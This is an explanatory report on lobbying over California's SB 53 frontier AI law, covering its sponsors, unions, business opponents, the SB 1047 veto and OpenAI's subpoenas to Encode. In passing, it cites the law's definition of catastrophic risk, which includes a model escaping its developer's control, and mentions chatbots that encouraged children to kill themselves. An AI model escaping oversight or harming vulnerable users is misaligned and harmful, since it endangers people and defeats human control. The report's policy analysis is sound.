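# Lobbying on California's SB 53 by trade associations, investors and advocacy groups

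## What was SB 53, and how could outside groups influence it?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried it through the Legislature in 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). It was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of such models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

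Many groups besides AI companies tried to shape SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and unions and civil-society organisations backed it. Business and technology associations tried to change or stop it, while venture-capital investors fought state regulation of AI models more generally. How much they could achieve depended on the procedure in Sacramento and, to an unusual degree, on Newsom's veto of an earlier Wiener bill.

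### What the law requires

Two thresholds, one for computation and one for revenue, determine who has duties under SB 53. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs), including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties.

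The duties centre on "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, reproduced with the bill's earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

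A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for such risks, reduces them, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The state sets no technical standard of its own. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, says the bill is based on companies "defining their own safety protocols", making them public and then having to keep to them.

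Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report. For most developers, this is a short document covering details such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

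Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer may not retaliate when an employee whose job is to assess or manage these risks reports a danger or a breach of the law. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for failures to publish, report or follow a framework, but only from a large frontier developer.

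The rest of the law sets up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and to report by 1 January 2027. Even the planning depends on funding from the Legislature.

### How a group influences a bill in Sacramento

Outside groups can influence a bill earliest by proposing it. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author". The "sponsor", a term Congress uses for the legislator, is the outside person or group with the idea. According to the League of California Cities' *Navigating the Legislative Process* (2020), the sponsor "searches for a legislator who agrees to be the author". Legislative Counsel then puts the idea into legal form, even if the sponsor has already written all the language. The author's staff prepare background for the committees, write talking points, solicit supporters and deal with opponents, according to California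 Globe, and a capable sponsor can do much of that work.

Legislators don't have to disclose outside groups' role in their bills. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* identified 712 sponsored bills in the 2013–14 session, and everyone its reporters interviewed thought the public record understated the practice. The bills' high success rate is weaker evidence of sponsors' power than it appears, since groups presumably choose ideas and legislators with a fair chance of success. Disclosure was hardly a problem for SB 53, because committee staff named the same three sponsors from the first hearing to the last.

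Outside organisations and individuals usually begin with a letter. They file their positions through an online portal, as Disability Rights California's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* explains. Committee staff then write an analysis for each hearing, in which they describe the bill, quote a few letters and list the registered positions. A position can be support, opposition or "oppose unless amended", in which case the group names the changes that could end its opposition.

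Testimony matters less than an outsider might expect. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the 11 September hearing, opens with Bauer-Kahan allowing two witnesses per side and two minutes per witness, a total of eight minutes of prepared argument on the final text. Others in the room could give their name, organisation and position. The California State Assembly advises groups to ask the bill author's office who else has written in, work with those who agree, and talk to committee members before the hearing.

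Groups bargain over amendments in such conversations with members, the author and committee staff, which leave only indirect traces. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and two technology associations thanked Wiener for "improvements made to the bill over the last several weeks", then asked for more. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the main analysis of the final bill, written by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that a long list of changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Neither passage shows who asked for which change first, or who else was asking.

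The governor is the last person outside groups can try to persuade. California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* lists urging him to sign or veto a bill among the ordinary forms of public engagement, along with meeting members of his administration. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a group that has lost in the Legislature can still win by persuading the governor to veto the bill. The governor's staff can also affect a bill well before it reaches his desk. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), published by Governor Gavin Newsom's office, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", so some of the bargaining over SB 53 took place with the administration, outside any committee.

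### The fight over SB 1047

All the groups involved had recently seen how much the governor's decision could matter. In 2024 Wiener had carried SB 1047, a much more demanding bill than SB 53. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, build in the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system. Penalties for violations that caused serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and 30% for a repeat.

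More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. They included AI companies, business associations, venture-capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco mayor London Breed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, dismissed the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies". Anjney Midha, a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that other states would copy it and that innovation would suffer inside and outside the country.

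Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute thought the opposition was so large because investors had mobilised a network of AI companies. He also thought the resulting campaign gave a false picture of public opinion, which polls showed to be broadly in favour of AI safety rules. Klein was not a neutral observer, since his institute backed the bill, but the presence of venture-capital firms on the list fits his account. The number of letters could not have contradicted the polls, because it does not measure public opinion.

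The campaign failed in the Legislature, which gave SB 1047 final approval at the end of August 2024. Newsom then vetoed the bill, giving two main objections. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Business associations had already been making the first argument. CalChamber and its partners later described their concern about risky models from small developers as consistent with their position on SB 1047. Given this overlap, they plausibly had some effect on the veto, but Newsom could have reached the same view without them.

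In the same message, he left room for a second bill. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", provided that it was based on evidence and science.

### The report that both sides quoted

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply the evidence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. They issued a draft in March 2025 and a final report on 17 June. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the report promoted a "trust, but verify" approach and did not endorse any specific legislation.

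Its main recommendations were about making more information available. The experts said developers should disclose their models' risks, the steps they take against those risks and their pre-release assessments. Developers should also have to report adverse events, while users could do so voluntarily. The experts thought whistleblower protection might need to extend beyond violations of law, because releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy can be dangerous without being illegal. They also emphasised independent evaluation. They warned against relying on any single threshold to decide whom to regulate, and wanted policymakers to be able to replace both the numbers and the metrics as the technology changed.

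These were good enough reasons to cite the report, but its origin made citing it almost compulsory. Newsom had vetoed one bill because it lacked an empirical basis, and had then chosen the people who would provide one. He would find it awkward to refuse anyone who could show that they wanted what those people recommended. Wiener had seen this early. When he introduced SB 53 in January, the bill only declared an intent to legislate, but it already mentioned the group's findings as possible content. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the final report "perhaps gave the green light" for the larger bill that followed in July.

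In a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length, the sponsors matched published safety protocols, pre-release risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection each with a passage in the report that recommends something similar. CalChamber and its partners instead cited the report's warnings that thresholds based on developer size could miss small firms with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that specific details of vulnerabilities need careful handling.

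Both sides could cite the report without misquoting it, because it set out principles, many with caveats, and not the specific numbers and deadlines a bill needs. For example, the argument about size applies to the $500 million revenue threshold, which determines who must publish a framework. It is weaker against the bill as a whole, because by September the bill required any developer above the computing threshold to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, regardless of revenue.

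The sponsors' claim that the bill followed the report was also weaker by then, because the bill had lost a requirement for independent audits. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this requirement had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. When Newsom signed the law, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes gave it fairly measured approval, writing that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

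### The bill's path through the Legislature

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of official actions, gives the dates and votes. The bill's successive texts show what changed between them.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces a statement of intent | |
| 27 February | His amendments insert CalCompute and whistleblower protection | |
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 13–0 |
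| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6–0 |
| 28 May | Senate floor | 37–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 8 July | Wiener's amendments add published safety protocols and incident reports | |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10–0 |
| 17 July | Amendments add annual third-party audits from 2030 | |
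| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 |
| 2 September | Amendments remove the audits | |
| 5 September | Amendments on the Assembly floor narrow the bill further | |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, second hearing | 12–1 |
| 12 September | Assembly floor | 59–7 |
| 13 September | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs the bill | |

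Other sources give different counts for two of these votes. The Senate floor analysis printed late on 12 September gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, but the roll call was not yet available. A later version names all 59 members who voted for the bill, so the final count is 59–7. Bloomberg Law reported the July hearing vote as 9–0 that day, and LegiScan's list of actions still shows that count, but the roll call lists ten names.

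SB 53 won unanimous votes in the spring, but until July it consisted of whistleblower protection and a plan for CalCompute, so those votes are little evidence of support for the law that Newsom signed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 16 supporters and no opposition in April. Amendments on 8 July added what became the core of the law, after the Senate had passed the bill and the Assembly Judiciary Committee had heard it. Senators next voted on it in September, when they could only accept or reject the Assembly's version, and eight voted no.

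The associations that disliked the new provisions had little time and few hearings in which to contest them. Fewer than ten weeks separated the July expansion from the final Senate vote, and only two Assembly committees heard the expanded bill. The associations got one extra opportunity because the floor amendments of 5 September were so substantial that Assembly Rule 77.2 required the bill to return to Bauer-Kahan's committee. That hearing, the one with the two-minute speeches, took place six days later.

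### What the lists of supporters and opponents can show

For that hearing, committee staff listed nine opponents of SB 53, of which five opposed it outright and four opposed it unless amended. They also listed 56 supporters, but three of those entries are versions of one name (Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice), so there were at most 54 separate supporters. SB 1047 had more than 150 opponents, who outnumbered its supporters by a little over three to one, so it must have had around fifty supporters. Support for the two bills was therefore about equal in number, and nearly all of the change was a drop in opponents.

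The lists are only a rough record of who took a position. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Senate staff, analysing the same text, listed 48 supporters and eight opponents, and did not separate outright opposition from "oppose unless amended". Their list of supporters includes the California Democratic Party and the Omidyar Network, which are missing from the Assembly's list, but leaves out the AI company Anthropic, which is on it. They quoted the Chamber of Progress's letter as the case against the bill but did not list the group as an opponent. In that letter, the group criticised a threshold of $100 million in training costs, which was not in the September text.

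A bigger difficulty is that every organisation gets one line, so CalChamber, which speaks for businesses across the state, counts the same as a laboratory at New York University. Groups that try to influence a bill in other ways may not appear at all. Neither list names Andreessen Horowitz, for example, despite its part in the fight over SB 1047. The lists are good evidence of which organisations registered a view and of how far the coalition for the bill extended beyond AI safety groups, but they don't show how hard anyone lobbied or whom legislators listened to.

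They also cannot show why the opposition shrank. SB 53 created no new regulator, gave no power to block a model's release and set far smaller penalties, so many of SB 1047's opponents may have had less to object to. Others may have judged that a bill based on the governor's report would be hard to stop, and left lobbying against it to their trade associations.

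## Who sponsored the bill, and what did they do for it?

SB 53's three sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They signed joint letters, but Encode and Secure AI Project mainly argued for disclosure by AI companies, while Economic Security California Action cared at least as much about CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

### Three groups with different aims

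Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. According to a summary of Zershaaneh Qureshi's (2026) interview with her, the group began as a network of unpaid students. It had trouble turning their energy into results, so it shifted to uniting groups that already had a stake in AI policy. It was still tiny when it worked on SB 53. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) counted three full-time employees, not including Revanur, who was in college.

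Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047, and in 2025 it was fighting a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. By its own count, it led five open letters against the moratorium in a month and a half, on behalf of more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, and Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, spoke for Encode on SB 53.

Secure AI Project had the lowest public profile of the three. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside signed the joint letters as a sponsor, and his comment on the July amendments was only about "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure".

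Economic Security California Action became involved in AI because of its concern about economic power. Its director, Teri Olle, objected that a few companies control the computing that AI research needs. The group named Amazon, Microsoft and Google in its *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025). Olle saw CalCompute as a "public option" that would let researchers and startups work without depending on those companies.

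In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is usually the group that had the idea, but Wiener traced SB 1047 to a series of dinners and salons with people who worked at AI companies or had founded startups. They worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges, he told two law scholars in an interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025, *Scaling Laws*). After SB 1047 was vetoed, he said, "we took the two pieces that were least controversial", CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and waited for the Working Group before adding more.

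Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) credits the sponsors with a larger role, describing a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three groups. Both accounts could be true, since people in the industry could have raised the problem and the sponsors could have organised the campaign. Neither account shows who drafted which clause.

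### The April letter on whistleblowers

The bill still contained only those two uncontroversial parts when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 8 April. In a letter the committee quoted, the sponsors argued for the whistleblower part.

The sponsors began with the researchers and engineers at AI companies, who are the people most likely to notice a danger first. Many work under broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which bar them from revealing company information or criticising the company. These agreements often restrict nearly every disclosure the law does not explicitly protect. As a result, the sponsors argued, an employee with a good-faith concern about public safety may be unable to report it even to a government authority.

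Existing whistleblower law only partly solves this problem. California's Labor Code forbids employers from silencing or punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. This protects employees who report most serious hazards in an established industry, because such hazards probably break some rule. The sponsors wrote that AI is "a nearly unregulated industry", so a company could do something dangerous without breaking the law, and an employee who reported it would have weaker protection.

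They therefore wanted essentially the same protection to cover reports of catastrophic risk and of false statements about a company's safety practices. The April text gave this protection to employees of developers that had used at least $100 million worth of computing to train a model. It also made retaliation easier to prove. If an employee showed that a report had contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

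The bill also required an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates to whoever filed one. The sponsors hoped the channel would bring problems to light without government involvement. They pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the requirement would codify "an emerging industry norm".

This was the sponsors' strongest argument because it holds however large or small the risks of AI turn out to be. A law that protects reports of illegal conduct does little in a field with few laws. In the passage of their letter that the committee's staff quoted, the sponsors described what contracts "may" or "can" prevent, but gave no example of an AI employee whom a contract had silenced. They also conceded that fear of dismissal might keep employees from using an internal channel. If so, the ban on retaliation mattered more than the channels,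 which several companies already had.

The bill's whistleblower protections became law in a narrower form. According to CalMatters, the enacted text protects employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which is a harder test to meet than the one in April. Only large frontier developers must run the anonymous reporting channel, and the September amendments removed protection for contractors.

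### The July letter and the light burden

The bill the sponsors were defending had grown much larger by 16 July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first heard it. The letter that committee staff quoted for that hearing already contained the four comparisons with the Working Group report.

| Working Group's view | Requirement in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Information on risks and on the steps taken against them is the foundation for understanding how developers manage risk | Large developers write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol |
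| Assessments before release, by developers and by outsiders, are early indicators of a model's effects on society | Large developers publish the results with each new model |
| Mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users together produce the most evidence | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General; members of the public may |
| Conduct can be risky and violate company policy without breaking a law, so policymakers "may consider" wider whistleblower protection | Employees may report catastrophic risks, or violations of SB 53, without retaliation |

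The bill matches the experts' advice most closely on incident reporting, where it adopted the combination they had recommended. The match is weakest on whistleblowers, because the experts only suggested that policymakers might consider wider protection. The sponsors also praised a provision letting the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, which followed the experts' advice to keep thresholds adaptable. The final bill removed that power and instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

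The sponsors also wrote that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies" and that its requirements for large ones were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Yet in the same letter they described AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks that companies were managing with no duty to inform the public. In a letter of 7 August to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, published by Encode (2025), they added that the bill's cost was "greatly outweighed by the benefits of avoiding catastrophic harm".

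These claims are hard to reconcile. If a company already tests its models and publishes a safety policy, a law requiring this adds little burden but also changes little. The bill can avert a catastrophe only if some company is doing less than it promised, or would later do less without the law.

The sponsors gave a clearer answer elsewhere. Encode said in its press release of 9 July 2025 that the bill would "level the playing field" by codifying commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made. A company that keeps its promises would be at less of a disadvantage against one that abandons them to save time or money. This is a coherent case for a cheap law with a large possible benefit. But the size of the benefit depends on how likely companies are to break their promises, and neither letter includes an estimate of that likelihood or an example of a broken promise.

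"Minimal" was also a poor description of some of the duties. The bill gave the state a legal right to incident reports and gave employees a special claim in court, neither of which companies' voluntary policies provided. By August it also required annual third-party audits from 2030, a start date the committee chose because the auditing industry was so young. The sponsors mentioned the audits in the first paragraph of their August letter, then repeated the July sentence about minimal requirements word for word.

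Their argument about the state's own costs was even weaker. They told the Appropriations Committee that a successful enforcement action would more than pay for the bill. But if every company complied, the state would collect no penalties and would still have to pay for receiving and reviewing incident reports.

### Testimony and publicity

Two sponsors testified at the committee's second hearing, on 11 September. Billen, representing Encode, spoke first. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said he had come to Sacramento a couple of weeks earlier with 20 high school and college students, who feared that AI was "going down the same path as unregulated social media". He said many companies had already promised basic safety testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises. He cited a recent letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta to a large AI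 developer as evidence that the industry was falling short.

Billen also defended the latest amendments, which he said came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. He praised them for adding transparency requirements for developers below the revenue threshold, although in July the sponsors had recommended the bill partly because it left smaller companies alone. He also said the amendments brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. Covering smaller developers did, but dropping audits did not.

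Olle used her two minutes to argue for CalCompute. She told the committee that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. New York's public cluster, Empire AI, already had more than 200 researchers working on problems such as climate modelling and cancer diagnosis. She added that the Little Hoover Commission had made a public cluster the top recommendation in its report on AI the previous autumn. Doug Subers, speaking for Secure AI Project, only stated the group's support for the bill.

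Encode's publicity drew on famous scientists as well as ordinary parents and young people. Its July release carried endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, who both warned of severe risks. On 24 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Encode (2025) and the youth group Design It For Us wrote to him with 21 other organisations, most of them concerned with children, privacy or the harms of technology. They argued that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and should not repeat the mistake. They said that if similar rules had existed then, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen could have come forward years earlier.

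The comparison with social media is a good argument for learning about risks early, but it doesn't describe SB 53 well. The damage the letter attributes to social media, to the lives of "an entire generation of young people", differs in kind from the catastrophic incidents the law covers. When asked on 11 September what he feared, Wiener mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, then said such cases "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

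The sponsors' side also cited polls, though not about SB 53 itself. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), a release from Economic Security Project, a group related to Olle's, cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults favoured safety and security over speed in AI development. The release doesn't give the question or the sample size. Wiener cited polling on SB 1047 that put support close to 80% statewide, and higher among tech workers. He said supporters and opponents had run some of it jointly, which makes a slanted question less likely. Kevin Frazier, one of his interviewers, doubted the value of AI polls, comparing them to asking whether quasars will end the world, when "no one knows, but it sounds scary". Both figures suggest that voters like the general idea of AI safety, but neither measures support for the particular duties in SB 53.

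### OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin in early August 2025, while SB 53 was in the Assembly. The subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit challenging OpenAI over its nonprofit mission and governance. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

Calvin published his account on 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one Tuesday as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode objected and handed over no documents. Calvin told Goldman that he had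 stayed quiet because he didn't want the bill's last weeks to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are routine when an outside group inserts itself into a lawsuit. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk and wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said the company's lawyers had hired their usual process server, and that deputies often do such work part-time. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin disputed this, because OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements.

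Kwon also published the list of nine requests, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *OpenAI #15* with commentary very hostile to the company. Six of the nine name Musk. The seventh request, however, covers all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involvement by Musk. Kwon explained that "all" is standard language, which lawyers for the two sides then narrow. That could explain why the request was so broad, but not why it included SB 53. Kwon had also written that OpenAI had been asking for some time who funded Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill, so the company's interest in who was behind SB 53 was deliberate.

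It is less clear that OpenAI meant to obstruct the bill. The company had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, an AI watchdog that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and signed the sponsors' August letter. Its subpoena didn't mention SB 53, Kwon said. This suggests that OpenAI was more worried about opposition to its restructuring than about the bill, and included SB 53 in Encode's subpoena because Encode worked on both.

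In August, a judge said the court was reconsidering its permission for part of OpenAI's evidence-gathering, "having seen the scope" of it, according to the Verge report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Encode kept lobbying after the subpoenas, and Billen testified about a month later. But the subpoenas put heavy pressure on the group, which had three employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

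### Questions about money and motives

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them, according to The Decoder. Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that people at Encode "actually care about this".

He specifically denied that Musk funded Encode, and OpenAI produced little evidence against this, but his denial did not identify who did fund the group. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile that predates SB 53, lists the Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors as funders. A representative of the Omidyar Network spoke in support of SB 53 at the September hearing.

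The three sponsors named none of their funders in their August letter or in their press releases on the July amendments and the signing. Encode had reasonable grounds to refuse OpenAI a full list of its donors, because a company could use such a list against people who want to regulate it. The refusal also meant the public could not judge the donors' interests for itself.

Frazier reminded Wiener that critics of the earlier bill, SB 1047, had accused its supporters of holding "cloak and dagger" sessions and hearing only one side of the safety debate. Wiener called this "conspiracy-brain". He said he had published an outline of the bill about six months before introducing it, texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, and sent later drafts to people who ended up opposing it. He said few responded. Wiener was defending his own conduct, but if his account is right, the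 opponents had an early chance to influence SB 1047 and did not take it.

### How the sponsors judged the law

Olle welcomed the signing, saying that CalCompute "will democratize access to critical AI infrastructure" and had arrived "not a moment too soon". In the Economic Security Project's release, she called the law "an investment in the computing power" for future innovation. SB 53 contains no such investment, since even the planning has yet to be funded. The sponsors knew this, because they had assured the Appropriations Committee in August that CalCompute would add no state cost without a separate appropriation.

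Revanur gave a more modest assessment in May 2026. She told Qureshi that the "real win" was that states such as California and New York, which had passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, were building the capacity to regulate and could act quickly if the federal government did not. She did not see the real win as the requirement that companies submit safety plans, since many had already been writing them voluntarily. Her assessment fits the "minimal" duties of the July letter better than the promise of avoiding catastrophic harm does. It is also harder to test, because the main benefit depends on laws and enforcement that may come later.

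By then, Encode was treating SB 53 as a law to defend and build on. Revanur said Encode had helped hold together a coalition against federal preemption, the effort in Congress to block or override state AI laws. The coalition included conservatives worried about family life, mothers who had lost children after they used AI companions, and performers who feared voice cloning. Leading the Future, a political action committee that had raised $125 million to fight AI regulation, was on the other side. Encode also argued that each state law made the next one easier to pass. Its best example was the third-party audit, which California had dropped from SB 53 and Illinois had since adopted.

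## What did unions and other supporters add?

Unions supported SB 53 but did not sponsor it, and its three sponsors never changed. In April, most of the other supporters were AI safety or AI policy groups. By September, the supporters also included three labour organisations, the University of California and more than a dozen groups concerned with children, young people or privacy.

### How the list grew

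Committee staff listed the bill's supporters for each hearing and described them in a line or two at the start of their analysis. Encode appears under three names in the July and September lists, so the table also gives totals that count it once.

| Hearing in 2025 | Entries | Separate organisations | Labour organisations | Staff's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April, Senate Judiciary | 16 | 16 | 0 | "a number of advocacy organizations" |
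| 16 July, Assembly Privacy | 40 | 38 | 2 | "a broad coalition of technology advocacy groups" |
| 11 September, Assembly Privacy | 56 | 54 | 3 | "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups, and Anthropic" |

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed the sponsors and 13 other groups as supporters. Nine of the 13 worked on AI safety or AI policy, including Redwood Research, Apart Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The other four were Oakland Privacy, the California branch of the progressive network Indivisible, a company called EarningsStream and Porn Free Colorado.

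The July list had 24 new names. Several were again AI safety groups, such as the AI Futures Project and the Existential Risk Observatory, and a few were small technology companies. Two unions also joined, SEIU California (the state arm of the Service Employees International Union) and the Iron Workers' district council. Other new supporters included the University of California and two children's advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned Common Sense Media in their summary but neither union.

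After July, all 38 organisations on the list of supporters stayed and 16 more joined. Only one of the newcomers, the Future of Life Institute, works mainly on AI safety. Eleven were groups concerned with young people, parents, education or privacy, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Public Interest Privacy Center. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's AFL-CIO federation, also joined.

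Those eleven seem to have registered late. None is on the list that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses verified on 9 September, but all are on the Assembly committee's list for 11 September. They may have registered together in the last days before the hearing, or written only to the Assembly. All eleven later signed a letter asking Newsom to support the bill.

### What the unions signed

SEIU California and the Iron Workers first appear on the July list, which doesn't show when they registered their support. Until 8 July the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, so either union could have first supported it before it required companies to publish anything about safety.

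The Federation was not on the list for 16 July, but on 7 August Ivan Fernandez signed the sponsors' letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on its behalf. Keith Dunn signed for the Iron Workers. The letter, published by Encode, had 34 signatories, but SEIU California and the University of California were not among them.

The Federation and the Iron Workers therefore endorsed the sponsors' argument for disclosure and incident reporting. The letter contains no separate union argument and doesn't mention jobs, wages, the effects of automation, or the seats the bill reserved for unions in planning CalCompute. It says CalCompute would help universities and startups, and expresses excitement about AI's potential to improve education, science and public services. The part most directly about workers is the whistleblower protection for employees of AI developers.

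SEIU California's reasons are even less clear, since it did not sign the letter and the September analysis lists it as a supporter without quoting it. It may have agreed with the sponsors, cared mainly about CalCompute or had some other reason.

The August letter supported a version of the bill with third-party audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, both of which the September amendments removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that outside auditors and "red-teamers", who probe a model for weaknesses, would no longer have that protection. All three labour organisations were still listed as supporters on 11 September, but they had had less than a week to respond to the final text, so this doesn't necessarily mean they approved of the changes.

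### Union seats and a university home for CalCompute

SB 53 gave unions a direct interest in planning CalCompute because three of the consortium's 14 seats are for "impacted workforce labor organizations". The Speaker of the Assembly appoints their representatives. Another four seats are for the University of California, other academic research institutions and national laboratories. The rest are for four technical experts and three representatives of public-interest groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

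The consortium must also analyse the state's technology workforce and recommend how CalCompute can give priority to current public-sector workers. It can only make recommendations, so this does not guarantee those workers jobs. The three union representatives would have a say in the plan, but their seats would give them no role in running the cluster, because the consortium dissolves once it submits its report.

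Some of these provisions were in the bill before any union appeared on the support list. The April text already asked for recommendations on the public-sector workforce and required the consortium to follow labour laws and standards. But the rules for choosing the consortium's members changed. ETO's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the earlier text, has the Secretary of Government Operations select eight members and the leaders of the two houses select three each, and also allows for staff from relevant state agencies. By July, the bill set a fixed number of seats for each category, including the three for unions, and had no category for agency staff.

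The first unions and the fixed seats both appeared between the April and July hearings, but none of the analyses connects them. A union may have asked for the seats, or Wiener's office may have offered them before any union took a position.

The university's interest was more obvious. The consortium had to make reasonable efforts to establish CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The April text already included this preference, before the university appeared as a supporter. But Senate staff warned that operating the cluster might cost the university an unknown but potentially significant amount, which donations would only partly offset. The Government Operations Agency said planning alone would cost about $2.5 million, but could not provide a breakdown.

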